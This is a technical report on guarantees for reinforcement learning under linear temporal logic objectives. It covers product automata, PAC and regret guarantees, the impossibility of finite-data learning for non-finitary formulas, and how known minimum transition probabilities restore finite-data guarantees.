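# What guarantees exist for policy optimisation under LTL constraints and discounted LTL objectives

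## Temporal rules for a learning agent, and the kinds of guarantee a method can offer

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating rules about behaviour that goes on forever. An LTL formula combines simple statements about a single moment, such as "the robot is in the office", with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and is true or false of an entire infinite sequence of moments. Computer scientists first used LTL to verify systems, following Amir Pnueli's work of 1977. Since about 2014, researchers have also used it to specify what an agent should achieve in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trying actions and observing what happens.

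Designers usually tell a learning agent what to do through a reward, a number that the agent collects at each step and tries to accumulate. Rewards are easy to optimise but hard to write. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes encoding desired behaviour in a reward function as a difficult challenge in applied work. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) adds that a single number does not distinguish what a designer requires from what the designer would merely like. The two main responses are LTL-constrained policy optimisation and discounted LTL. In the first, the agent minimises a quantity such as time or energy, but only among policies that satisfy an LTL formula well enough. In the second, formulas take values between 0 and 1, and later events count for less.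 Both come with theorems, but the theorems offer different kinds of guarantee, and a reader who confuses them may expect too much of the trained system.

### The environment and the policy

Nearly all of this work models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, an initial state s₀ and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The learner usually knows S and A but not P. For LTL, the model also includes a labelling function L, which gives the atomic propositions (basic true-or-false statements) that hold in each state.

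This report uses an example from Voloshin and colleagues throughout, in which a robot on a grid has to walk between the office and the coffee room forever. The states are the squares of the grid, and the actions are moves to neighbouring squares. The label o holds in the office, c holds in the coffee room, and neither holds anywhere else. If the wheels sometimes slip, P gives the probability that a move ends on the wrong square.

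A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markovian or memoryless policy looks only at the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far, and either kind may randomise. Once the policy is fixed no choices remain, and the MDP produces infinite runs s₀, s₁, s₂, … with definite probabilities. In standard reinforcement learning the value of a policy is its expected discounted reward,

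E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ],

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of the same reward now. The distant future hardly matters, and so, as Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, point out, small changes in the transition probabilities make only small changes in the value. An LTL formula without discounting has no such cushion.

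### What the formulas mean

LTL builds formulas from atomic propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators. Let w be an infinite sequence of labels, and let its i-th tail be what remains after removing the first i entries.

- X φ ("next") holds of w if φ holds of the tail that starts one step later.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds of w if ψ holds of some tail and φ holds of every earlier one. The second formula must come true at some point; φ holding forever is not enough.
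- F φ ("eventually") abbreviates "true U φ".
- G φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F¬φ: there is no tail on which φ fails.

Four short patterns cover much of what designers ask for.

- G ¬a is a safety rule: a never happens. The robot never enters the stairwell.
- F a is reachability: a happens at least once.
- GF a is recurrence: at every moment, an occurrence of a is present or still to come, so that a happens infinitely often.
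- FG a is stability: from some moment on, a holds without interruption.

Yang and colleagues express three classic control tasks this way. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, driving a car to the top of a hill is F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is FG up. GF and FG are easy to confuse, but a lamp that blinks forever satisfies GF on and violates FG on.

The patterns also differ in what a finite part of a run can prove. A single visit to a proves F a true and G ¬a false. No finite part of a run can prove or disprove GF a or FG a, because the rest of the run can still satisfy or violate either one.

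The robot's task is GF(o ∧ XF c). F c means that the robot is in the coffee room now or later, and XF c means that it is there at some strictly later moment. o ∧ XF c therefore holds whenever the robot is in the office and will visit the coffee room later, and the prefix GF requires infinitely many such moments. The formula is equivalent to GF o ∧ GF c, because if coffee visits never stop, there is always another one ahead.

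Each run either satisfies the formula or does not. The satisfaction probability of a policy π, written V(π), is the probability that a run produced by π satisfies the formula. V_max is the highest satisfaction probability that any policy attains.

### From the formula to an automaton

It may seem that nobody could check an infinite run against a formula. An automaton reduces the check to bookkeeping. A Büchi automaton is a finite machine that reads the labels of a run one at a time, changes state as it goes, and accepts the run if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. Three states are enough for the robot:

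- q₀, waiting for the office. On reading o the automaton moves to q₁; otherwise it stays.
- q₁, waiting for coffee. On reading c it moves to q₂; otherwise it stays.
- q₂, one round complete. This is the accepting state. On reading o the automaton moves to q₁, and on anything else it returns to q₀.

If a robot walks back and forth forever, its run visits q₂ infinitely often. If it stays in the coffee room after its first round, the run visits q₂ only once and then remains in q₀, so the automaton rejects it.

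This automaton is deterministic, meaning that each label leads to exactly one next state. No deterministic Büchi automaton captures FG a, because it would have to detect the last interruption of a as the last one when it happened. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) can capture it by allowing a small amount of choice. An LDBA has an initial part and a deterministic part. All accepting states lie in the deterministic part, and a run that enters that part never leaves it. A run can move from the initial part to the deterministic part by a jump, which changes the automaton state without reading a label.

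Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example FG a ∧ G ¬c, which means that c never happens and that from some point on a always does. In its initial part, the automaton only checks for c. It can jump to the accepting state at any moment, which amounts to a guess that from then on a will always hold and c never will. If the guess is wrong, the automaton enters a dead end.

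The automaton cannot be allowed free choice everywhere, because some choices need knowledge of the future. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of an automaton that accepts every sequence of the letters a and b but has to guess each letter before reading it. If fair coin tosses choose the letters, the sequence belongs to the automaton's language with probability 1, but the probability of guessing well enough for an accepting run is 0. In general, the probability computed with a nondeterministic automaton can fall below the true satisfaction probability. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good for MDPs if the maximum values of these two probabilities are equal in every finite MDP. The usual constructions of LDBAs from formulas have this property, and everything that follows depends on it.

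Deterministic Rabin automata are the older alternative. They need no jumps, but their acceptance condition requires visiting some states infinitely often and others only finitely often, which is awkward to turn into a reward. With an LDBA, an agent that jumps too early cannot take the jump back, a problem Hahn and colleagues discuss under the name of forgiveness. This is harmless for a planner that knows the whole environment, but it can harm a learner that tries things out.

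### The product MDP, and where the memory comes from

The next step is to run the environment and the automaton side by side. A state of the product MDP is a pair (m, b), where m is a state of the environment and b is a state of the automaton. When the agent takes an ordinary action, m changes according to P, and b changes according to the label that the automaton reads. Jumps become additional actions that change b but not m. A product state (m, b) is accepting if b is accepting. A grid of 100 squares combined with the three-state automaton above gives a product with 300 states.

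The learner can use this construction without knowing P. As Perez and colleagues note, it can form the product on the fly by acting in the real environment, reading the label, updating the automaton and pairing the environment's state with the automaton's.

The product also solves a problem with memory. Suppose the robot is in the corridor halfway between the two rooms. Which way it should turn depends on which room it visited last, but its grid position doesn't record that. A deterministic memoryless policy always turns the same way there, so it fails. A randomised one can succeed, because a robot that wanders at random along a simple corridor visits both rooms infinitely often with probability 1, though slowly. Randomisation isn't enough for every task. For example, imagine a junction with a coffee room on the left, from which the robot returns to the junction, and an office on the right,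 where it stays for good. If the task is to visit the coffee room exactly once before the office, a memoryless robot that turns right with probability p succeeds only by turning left and then right, which has probability (1 − p)p, at most 1/4. A robot that remembers whether it has visited the coffee room can succeed every time.

In the product MDP, the automaton's state is that memory. "Corridor, waiting for coffee" and "corridor, waiting for the office" are different states, so a memoryless policy on the product can turn in opposite directions in them. Shao states the general result that a deterministic memoryless policy that maximises the probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often in the product yields a deterministic finite-memory policy on the original MDP that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The translation from formula to automaton produces the memory,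 so the designer does not have to construct it by hand.

### Why satisfaction reduces to reaching a safe region

The remaining task is to find a policy on the product that visits accepting states infinitely often with the highest possible probability. The key concept is the end component, which is a set of states E, together with a set of allowed actions in each state, such that no allowed action can lead out of E and every state of E can be reached from every other through allowed actions. An end component is maximal if no larger end component contains it. An accepting maximal end component (AMEC) is a maximal end component with at least one accepting state.

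*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses a two-part theorem from earlier work on probabilistic verification. First, whatever policy the agent follows, its run ends up inside some end component with probability 1. Second, once inside an end component, the agent can stay there forever while trying every allowed action in every state, also with probability 1.

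The reduction follows quickly. A satisfying run visits some accepting state infinitely often. The end component in which the run settles must then contain that accepting state, and hence it lies within an AMEC. So no policy can satisfy the formula with a higher probability than that of reaching an AMEC. This bound is also attainable, because an agent inside an AMEC can keep touring the whole of it, accepting state included, without ever leaving. Therefore

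V_max = the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching the union of the AMECs.

Voloshin and colleagues therefore split the policy in two. A transient policy brings the agent to an AMEC, which is an ordinary reachability problem. A recurrent policy then takes over, and if satisfying the formula is the only goal, it can pick uniformly at random among the allowed actions. An agent can stay inside an AMEC and still violate its formula, as a robot does if it stands still in the office.

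The allowed actions in an end component must have no chance of leaving it, because even a small fixed risk becomes a certainty if the agent takes it forever. Suppose a short cut between the rooms runs along the top of a staircase, and each crossing carries a 1% risk of a fall into a basement with no way out. A single crossing is fairly safe, but after 500 the robot has less than a 1% chance of still being upstairs, and if it uses the short cut forever, it is certain to fall. Halving the risk would not change that.

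If P is known, standard algorithms compute the AMECs, and the best policy for reaching them, in time polynomial in the size of the product. Finding the AMECs requires knowing only which transitions have a probability above zero. But a learner has to infer this from samples, and a transition it has never observed may be impossible or just rare.

Settings also differ in what the learner may sample. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each sample starts where the last one ended, unless the agent resets to the initial state. A generative model is a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Yang and colleagues treat ordinary reinforcement learning as the special case in which the learner may query only the state it is in.

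A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads the events of a run and gives a reward on each transition. For the robot, it could have two states, "waiting for the office" and "waiting for coffee", and give a reward of 1 whenever the robot reaches the coffee room after the office. Unlike an LTL formula, which specifies what should happen, a reward machine specifies how the agent is rewarded. According to Shao, reward machines are as expressive as regular expressions, which describe finite sequences, and so are less expressive than LTL. For example, the two-state machine does not distinguish a robot that makes very many rounds from one that never stops.

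### What "guarantee" can mean

Suppose an algorithm works on an unknown MDP and has a policy πₙ after each round n. We want to know that V(πₙ) is close to V_max. The theorems in this literature address this goal in different ways.

Many of these guarantees are about an objective rather than an algorithm. They concern a surrogate reward, usually given at accepting states of the product, which a standard reward-maximising method can then pursue. Ideally, a theorem shows that every policy that maximises the surrogate also maximises V, but this does not hold for every surrogate. Hahn and colleagues (2018) compare a policy that is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 probability of making one at every step and a 0.5 probability of never making one. The first policy is better for the formula, with satisfaction probability 1 against 1/2. However, a reward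 of 1 per accepting transition favours the second policy, which averages 0.5 per step against 0.1 for the first.

Shao shows that, for some upper bound on the rewards and some discount factor, the optimal policies match. Suitable values depend on the MDP, and Shao derives safe ones from the number of states and p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability in P. Yang and colleagues identify a weaker family of objectives, which agree with the LTL formula only as some parameter approaches a limit that no actual training run reaches. Even Shao's stronger guarantee does not establish whether any algorithm finds the optimum, or how well a policy that is only nearly optimal on the surrogate does on the formula.

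That an algorithm gets there is a separate theorem. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, define an asymptotic guarantee as

V(πₙ) → V_max as n → ∞, with probability 1.

Shao proves a result of this type for Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each state. Convergence in the limit gives no information about the quality of the policy at any particular n. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a stronger result for reachability. With probability 1, their algorithm passes a finite stage after which it produces only optimal policies, and they relate that stage to the gap in value between optimal and suboptimal policies. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, and a convergent sequence drawn from finitely many values must eventually stop changing, so the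 new part is the link between the stage and properties of the MDP, not the stage's existence. But the learner does not know those properties, so someone watching the training could not tell whether the stage had passed.

A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") is about a finite amount of data. The user picks an error ε and a failure probability δ. After N samples, the algorithm returns a policy π with

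Pr[ V(π) ≥ V_max − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

If the best policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.90 and the user picks ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the returned policy satisfies it with probability at least 0.85, except in at most one training run out of a hundred. The usual definition also requires N to be at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm achieves this in all environments unless a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide the formula. In PAC theorems for the rest of LTL, N therefore also depends on some other property of the environment, such as p_min. A user who doesn't know that property can't use the theorem to decide when to stop. The theorem also doesn't cover what the agent does while it collects the N samples.

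Yang and colleagues use the name PAC-MDP for the guarantee just described, but it is also commonly used for a bound on mistakes, under which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of rounds n in which V(πₙ) < V_max − ε is at most N, however long the agent keeps going. An agent with a PAC guarantee can stop learning after N samples and keep the policy it has, so that all its bad rounds fall in the learning phase. Conversely, given a mistake bound of N, one can draw a policy at random from the first 100N rounds, of which at most one in a hundred is bad. The mistake bound does not limit when the bad rounds occur, so they may come long after the agent has started to look reliable. Discounted LTL, whose semantics give little weight to distant events, does admit a PAC-MDP algorithm, as Alur and colleagues show in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023).

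Regret adds up the shortfall instead of counting bad rounds. After K rounds it is

Regret(K) = (V_max − V(π₁)) + (V_max − V(π₂)) + … + (V_max − V(π_K)),

and an algorithm is regret-free if this sum grows more slowly than K, so that the average shortfall goes to zero. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, present the first such algorithm for LTL, with a separate procedure for learning which transitions are possible that needs to know a minimum transition probability. They recommend the approach on the ground that asymptotic guarantees "give no insight into the transient performance during the learning phase". Palasamudram and colleagues reply that regret-free guarantees are significantly weaker than asymptotic ones, since they permit infinitely many non-optimal policies.

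Convergence and regret bounds each guarantee something the other does not. An algorithm that plays optimally except in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, where its policy fails completely, has failed about √K times after K rounds. Its average shortfall is therefore about 1/√K, which goes to zero even though the algorithm never stops failing. Convergence rules this out and also implies that the average shortfall goes to zero, so in that sense it is the stronger property. But a regret bound with explicit constants limits the average shortfall after a given number of rounds, such as ten thousand, which a convergence theorem alone does not. The average may matter most for a system that keeps learning while in use. If the designers instead freeze a policy and deploy it, a regret bound does not tell them whether that policy is one of the good ones.

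Some algorithms give a weaker guarantee. They run for as long as the user allows, then return a policy and whatever error bound ε the data support. Yang and colleagues call this a best-effort guarantee and cite as their example a reachability algorithm that Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger published in 2019. The user learns ε only at the end, and it may be 1, which is vacuous because satisfaction probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

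More data do not always narrow such an interval. Palasamudram and colleagues describe a small MDP containing an end component with no target state, where the usual updates leave the lower bound at the initial state at 0.5 and the upper bound at 1 forever. Merging each end component into a single state before updating fixes this. A valid interval is still useful, because the user can see when it is too wide to be informative, but the user cannot tell in advance from the guarantee how wide it will be when the time runs out.

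All of these guarantees concern a policy's satisfaction probability, and none of them prevents the agent from breaking the rule while it learns. The algorithm of Perez and colleagues is an example. Until the agent has tried an action in a given state a set number of times, the algorithm assumes that the action leads straight to success, which draws the agent towards whatever it has not yet explored. This is a sound way to collect data, and their PAC theorem depends on it. But if the formula is "never enter the stairwell", the algorithm assumes that stepping into the stairwell leads to success until the robot has done it that many times. The resulting falls do no harm in a simulator, but with a physical robot they are real violations of the rule that the final policy will obey.

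Compliance during training is therefore a separate guarantee that, with high probability, no run violates the rule at any point in learning. It makes sense mainly for safety rules, because no finite training run can violate GF(o ∧ XF c). It also requires prior information about which actions are dangerous, since the agent isn't allowed to learn this by trying them. It doesn't guarantee that the final policy is good at anything else. For example, a robot that never leaves its starting square satisfies G ¬stairwell throughout training but fetches no coffee.

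## Why no finite amount of data is enough for most LTL formulas

For most LTL formulas, no amount of data chosen in advance is guaranteed to be enough to train an agent. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula has a PAC learning algorithm that works in every environment if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. This condition excludes reachability, ordinary safety rules and the robot's task of walking between the office and the coffee room forever.

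### Formulas that a finite run can settle

The theorem relies on Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli's 1987 classification, which sorts LTL formulas by how much of a run one must see to tell whether the run satisfies them. Three of its seven classes matter here.

- Guarantee formulas: if a run satisfies the formula, some finite beginning of the run already proves it. F a is an example. The name has nothing to do with guarantees about algorithms.
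- Safety formulas: if a run violates the formula, some finite beginning already proves the violation. G ¬a is an example.
- Finitary formulas: there is a number H such that the first H steps decide the matter for every run. For a ∧ Xa, which means that a holds now and at the next step, H is 2.

The finitary formulas are exactly those that belong to both of the other classes. If a formula is in both, every run reaches a point after which nothing can change whether the run satisfies the formula. Since there are only finitely many possible labels, a single H works for all runs. F a is not a safety formula, because a run that has not yet visited a may still do so. The robot's task, GF o ∧ GF c, is in neither class.

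Whether a formula is finitary depends on its meaning, not its operators. For example, F a ∨ G ¬a contains two operators with no time limit, but it is finitary because it is true of every run. In practice, most finitary formulas are rules with an explicit deadline, such as "stay out of the stairwell for the next 100 steps", which in plain LTL takes a conjunction of a hundred terms.

### Two environments that look the same

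The core of the proof is a pair of three-state environments. Both can be pictured as a robot in a lobby, g, with two faulty lift buttons, a₁ and a₂. Each press has a probability p of working and otherwise leaves the robot in the lobby. In the first environment, M₁, button a₁ leads to the office, h, and button a₂ leads to a basement, q. In the second, M₂, the buttons are swapped. The robot cannot leave the office or the basement once it arrives. The formula is F h, so the best policy is to keep pressing a₁ in M₁ and a₂ in M₂, which succeeds with probability 1 in each case.

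No policy does well in both. Whatever the robot presses, it leaves the lobby sooner or later with probability 1, and the time of its departure has the same distribution in M₁ and M₂, because both buttons work equally often. If the press that takes it out of the lobby is a₁, the robot succeeds in M₁ and fails in M₂, and if it is a₂, the reverse holds. Therefore, for every policy π, including policies that randomise or use the whole history,

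V(π in M₁) + V(π in M₂) = 1.

A policy within ε of optimal must have a value of at least 1 − ε. For ε below 1/2, no policy can reach this in both environments.

Suppose the learner takes N samples and no press ever works. Such data are equally likely in M₁ and M₂, so the learner cannot tell them apart and returns the same policy, or chooses randomly from the same distribution over policies, in both. No policy is good in both environments, so in at least one of them the learner fails with probability at least 1/2, given that it saw no press work.

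The probability that N samples contain no working press is at least (1 − p)^N. In the less favourable environment, the overall probability of failure is therefore at least ½(1 − p)^N. A PAC guarantee allows at most δ, which gives

½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, and hence N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

The inequality reverses in the last step because log(1 − p) is negative. The bound grows without limit as p approaches zero. For δ = 0.05, it is 22 samples at p = 0.1, about 2,302 at p = 0.001 and about 2.3 million at p = 0.000001.

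The quantities that a PAC bound may depend on do not change as p shrinks. Both environments still have three states and two actions, and ε and δ stay the same. So no formula for N in terms of these quantities can be correct, even one that grows exponentially. If a user settles on a million samples, then in an environment with p = 0.000000001 the learner has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a single press work. If it sees none work, it can only guess, and a robot that always presses the wrong button satisfies the formula with probability 0 instead of 1.

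The same pair of environments shows that no finite amount of data is enough for the safety rule G ¬q, "never enter the basement", because the robot avoids the basement exactly when it reaches the office.

The derivation also holds for a learner with a generative model, because it already assumes that the learner spends all N samples on the buttons. M₁ and M₂ differ only in what the two buttons do in the lobby, so querying any other state gives no information about which environment the learner is in. Querying a button shows a working press with probability p, just as a real press does. A generative model can save the learner the walk to the lobby, but working presses remain just as rare.

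### From one formula to all the others

So far the argument covers F h and G ¬q. To extend it to every non-finitary formula, Yang and colleagues use what they call uncommittable words, a word being a sequence of labels. Take an infinite word that begins with a finite part w_a and then repeats a finite part w_b forever, and suppose the formula is true of it. The word is uncommittable if there are finite words w_c and w_d such that the formula is false of

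w_a, then w_b repeated i times, then w_c, then w_d forever,

for every number i. In other words, a run can follow the pattern for as long as it likes and still end up on the wrong side. A word of which the formula is false can be uncommittable too, with true and false exchanged.

For the robot's task, one example takes w_b to be "office, coffee", w_c to be empty and w_d to be "corridor". Repeating w_b forever satisfies the task, but after any number of repetitions the robot can still violate it by stopping in the corridor for good. For F h, the uncommittable word is the one in which h never occurs. A finitary formula has no uncommittable words, because its first H steps decide whether it is satisfied, and enough repetitions of w_b fill those steps.

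The lobby then becomes a loop, which for the robot's task is a circuit through the office and the coffee room with the two buttons at its end. Most presses send the robot round again. A press that works takes it either to a second circuit, where it visits both rooms forever, or to a corridor with no exit. M₁ and M₂ again differ only in which button leads where. The robot leaves the first circuit with probability 1, and it satisfies its task if and only if it then reaches the second circuit. Every policy therefore has the same probability of satisfying GF o ∧ GF c as of satisfying "eventually reach the second circuit", so the same lower bound applies. The definition covers every i because the robot may leave after any number of rounds.

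We still have to show that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable word. Such a formula lies outside the guarantee class or outside the safety class. Suppose it is not a guarantee formula, and we translate it into a deterministic Rabin automaton. If no accepting cycle had a path to a rejecting cycle, then any run that entered an accepting cycle would satisfy the formula whatever it did next. A finite prefix would then prove satisfaction, which would make the formula a guarantee formula. So some reachable accepting cycle has a path to a rejecting cycle. The labels on a path to the accepting cycle give w_a, the accepting cycle gives w_b, the connecting path gives w_c, and the rejecting cycle gives w_d. For formulas outside the safety class, the same argument works with accepting and rejecting cycles swapped.

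The theorem applies to every non-finitary LTL formula, not just to some hard ones. For each such formula, there is a pair of environments in which no PAC bound can hold.

### Why a deadline restores learnability

The lift example also shows why finite data can be enough for finitary formulas. Suppose the objective is "reach the office within 100 steps" instead of F h. At p = 0.000001, even the best policy succeeds with a probability of only about 0.0001, so for ε = 0.05 the wrong button is as acceptable as the right one. A transition too rare to observe changes the probability of success within a fixed number of steps too little to matter.

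For the general proof, Yang and colleagues compile the finitary formula into an automaton that reaches a verdict within H steps. They run it alongside the environment and pay a reward of 1 when it accepts. This turns the task into an ordinary reward problem with a finite horizon, for which Dann and colleagues had published a PAC algorithm in 2019. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples is at most of the order of

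( |S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε ) · log(1/δ),

where |S| counts the states of the combined system. The automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so a finitary formula is learnable in principle but not always cheaply. A designer who approximates "never" by a longer and longer deadline also pays for it: a horizon ten times as long multiplies the two terms by 1,000 and 10,000.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, extend this idea to any objective that assigns a number to each infinite run. They prove that such an objective is PAC-learnable if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that runs with the same first H steps receive values within ε of each other. Their definition of PAC-learnable requires only that some bound on N exists, not that it is polynomial. An LTL formula only takes the values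 0 and 1, so for LTL the horizon condition amounts to being finitary. Discounted objectives meet it because their later terms shrink. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The counterexample is an objective that is 1 for every sequence except abaabaaab…, in which the blocks of a keep growing. It fails the condition because no finite horizon separates that sequence from all others. It is still PAC-learnable because no finite-state process produces the sequence with positive probability, so every policy scores 1. They know of no objective in use that resembles this one.

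### The effect in existing algorithms

Yang and colleagues also tested fifteen algorithms that people use, because a lower bound for all algorithms does not show how these ones behave. The fifteen combine five ways of turning a formula into a reward with three standard learning methods (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA). The main experiment used the formula F h and one of the two lift environments, with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 values of N from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they estimated how often the algorithm returned a policy within ε = 0.1 of optimal, repeating the runs until the standard deviation of the estimate was at most 0.01.

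For every p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as N increased. The rise came at larger N for smaller p, and the paper describes the number of samples needed for a success rate of 0.9 as growing exponentially as p fell. Successive values of p differed by a constant factor, so growth proportional to 1/p would also look exponential from one value to the next. The lower bound grows at roughly that rate: for δ = 0.1, it rises from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to 1,609 at p = 0.001.

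The second experiment used a grid world in which the agent had to reach a goal and some squares trapped it permanently. Each move failed with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and N ran from 3,540 to 90,000, or to 150,000 for algorithms that needed longer. The results were similar. Both environments are tiny and both formulas are reachability formulas, so only the proof covers recurrence and stability formulas. All the algorithms converged in the main experiment, using learning rates and exploration schedules that the experimenters had chosen to make this possible. But a user who doesn't know p doesn't know which curve applies, and so can't tell whether 10,000 samples are plenty or almost useless.

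### An independent result for safety rules

At about the same time, *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proved that no PAC-MDP algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications, using the definition of PAC-MDP that bounds mistakes.

Their environments also come in pairs. For example, a robot that must never fall can stay in its first room or move permanently to a second one. In one version, the floor of the second room has a small probability p of collapsing at each step. In the other version, the floor of the first room does. Staying put forever succeeds with probability 1 in the first version and 0 in the second. Again, for ε below 1/2, no policy is good in both.

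Suppose an algorithm had a mistake bound of N that held with probability 0.9. If p is small enough, then with probability at least 0.9 no floor collapses while the algorithm produces its first 2N + 1 policies. When no floor collapses, the algorithm's observations are the same in both versions. Each of the 2N + 1 policies is bad in at least one version, so more than N of them are bad in at least one version. But by the mistake bound, each version has probability at least 0.8 that no floor collapses and at most N policies are bad. These are mutually exclusive outcomes of the same process, so they cannot both have probability at least 0.8.

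According to Alur and colleagues, the problem is that safety rules, unlike discounted rewards, are not robust to small errors in the estimated transition probabilities. The two versions of the robot's rooms differ by only p in each transition probability, but a robot that plans with the wrong version is certain to fall.

This theorem is weaker than Yang and colleagues' because a single unlearnable safety rule is enough to prove it. It does not establish which other formulas are learnable, and it does not cover generative models. Its advantage is that it addresses the mistake bound directly, although Yang and colleagues state that their proof can be adapted to that definition.

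### What the theorem leaves open

No number of samples fixed in advance is enough for all environments, but this does not rule out an algorithm whose policies converge to the optimum. In the lift example, (1 − p)^N goes to zero as N grows for every fixed p, so a robot that keeps experimenting will eventually see a button work and know which one to press. However, no number of attempts fixed in advance is enough for every p. In 2021, Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem whether any algorithm converges in the limit for all of LTL. According to *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026), two earlier algorithms have asymptotic guarantees, one by Palasamudram and colleagues for reachability and one published by Le and colleagues in 2024 for full LTL.

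Prior knowledge also matters because the proof relies on making p arbitrarily small. This is not possible if the user knows a positive lower bound on every non-zero transition probability. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) describes such a bound as removing a "rare-transition barrier".

Finally, the theorem is about the worst-case environment. If the lift buttons work one time in ten, a few dozen presses will almost certainly reveal which is which, and the robot's policy will be optimal, even though nobody could have guaranteed this beforehand. Alur and colleagues note that existing LTL algorithms have worked well in practice, even in environments with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible. Good results in one environment are therefore consistent with the theorem, but they don't guarantee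 that the same number of samples will be enough in another.

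## What must be known in advance for a finite-data guarantee

The impossibility theorem depends on transitions that are too rare for a fixed number of samples to reveal. A finite-data guarantee therefore requires information that limits how rare such transitions can be, or how long a run can take to show where it will end up. Researchers have used lower bounds on the transition probabilities, lists of the possible transitions and several measures of waiting time. All the algorithms below maximise only the satisfaction probability, with no cost to minimise.

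### How a minimum transition probability reveals the graph

The graph of an MDP records which transitions have a probability above zero, but not the probabilities themselves. An observed transition certainly belongs to the graph, so a learner can only go wrong by missing one. Suppose the user knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. If the learner tries an action n times in the same state, it misses a given possible transition with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n. For this to be at most δ, it needs

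n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p_min.

For p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this is 459 tries. A user who knows that the lift buttons work with probability at least 0.01 can therefore tell M₁ from M₂ with 99% confidence after 459 presses.

Learning the whole graph takes more tries per action, but the number grows only logarithmically with the number of transitions. The probabilities of an action's outcomes add up to 1, so an action has at most 1/p_min possible outcomes in each state, and the MDP has at most |S||A|/p_min transitions. Palasamudram and colleagues divide δ equally among them. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves, there are at most 40,000 transitions, and the requirement rises from 459 to 1,513 tries for each move in each square. A p_min ten times smaller requires about ten times as many tries. Majumdar and colleagues use a more cautious test from Voloshin and colleagues,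 whose sample size grows roughly as 1/p_min².

Knowing the graph solves much of an LTL problem, because the graph determines the accepting maximal end components (AMECs), the regions in which an agent can satisfy its formula with certainty. The automaton adds no randomness, so the environment's graph determines the product's graph. Majumdar and colleagues point out that a user who has learned the environment's graph can reuse it for other formulas.

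Whether anyone can know p_min depends on where the randomness comes from. A simulator's developer can find it in the code, and the designer of a randomised protocol knows the probabilities. For a physical robot, the bound has to cover faults that nobody has seen yet. Data can refute a proposed bound by showing a transition that occurs too rarely, but they cannot confirm it. An error in the bound can also go unnoticed. If the user assumes 0.01 and the true value is 0.001, the chance that 459 tries miss the transition is 63%, but the user believes it is 1%.

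### From the graph to a policy

Knowing the graph is not enough for a PAC guarantee. Suppose that each lift button can now lead to either place. In one environment, a working press of a₁ leads to the office with probability 0.9 and to the basement otherwise, and a₂ does the reverse. The other environment has the same graph but swaps the buttons. The best policy succeeds with probability 0.9 in each environment, but the values of any single policy in the two environments still add up to 1, so for ε below 0.4 no policy is within ε of optimal in both. For any fixed number of presses, the buttons could work so rarely that the user couldn't reliably tell the environments apart. The user therefore also has to know how rarely the buttons work, or how long to wait.

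Fu and Topcu's 2014 algorithm relies on the graph. Perez and colleagues describe it as a PAC algorithm for LTL that learns from ordinary runs but requires the user to know which transitions are possible. Majumdar and colleagues classify it as a method for finite-horizon formulas and note that its sample bound grows with the horizon. Under either description, the lift example shows why the graph must come with some limit on time. Designers can sometimes supply a graph from a floor plan or a circuit diagram, but omitting a transition assumes that it is impossible, and a floor plan does not show transitions caused by wheels slipping.

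A known p_min gives the learner both the graph and a limit on rarity. According to Perez and colleagues, Brázdil and colleagues used it in 2014 to obtain PAC guarantees for reachability without a deadline, and described how to extend the method to LTL. The reachability algorithm that Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger published in 2019 uses the same knowledge to compute an interval for the best success probability. After n tries of an action, it lowers each observed frequency by a margin

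c = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

which is about 0.016 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01. The margins leave some probability unassigned. To compute the lower end of the interval, the algorithm assumes that this remainder leads to failure, and to compute the upper end, it assumes that it leads to success.

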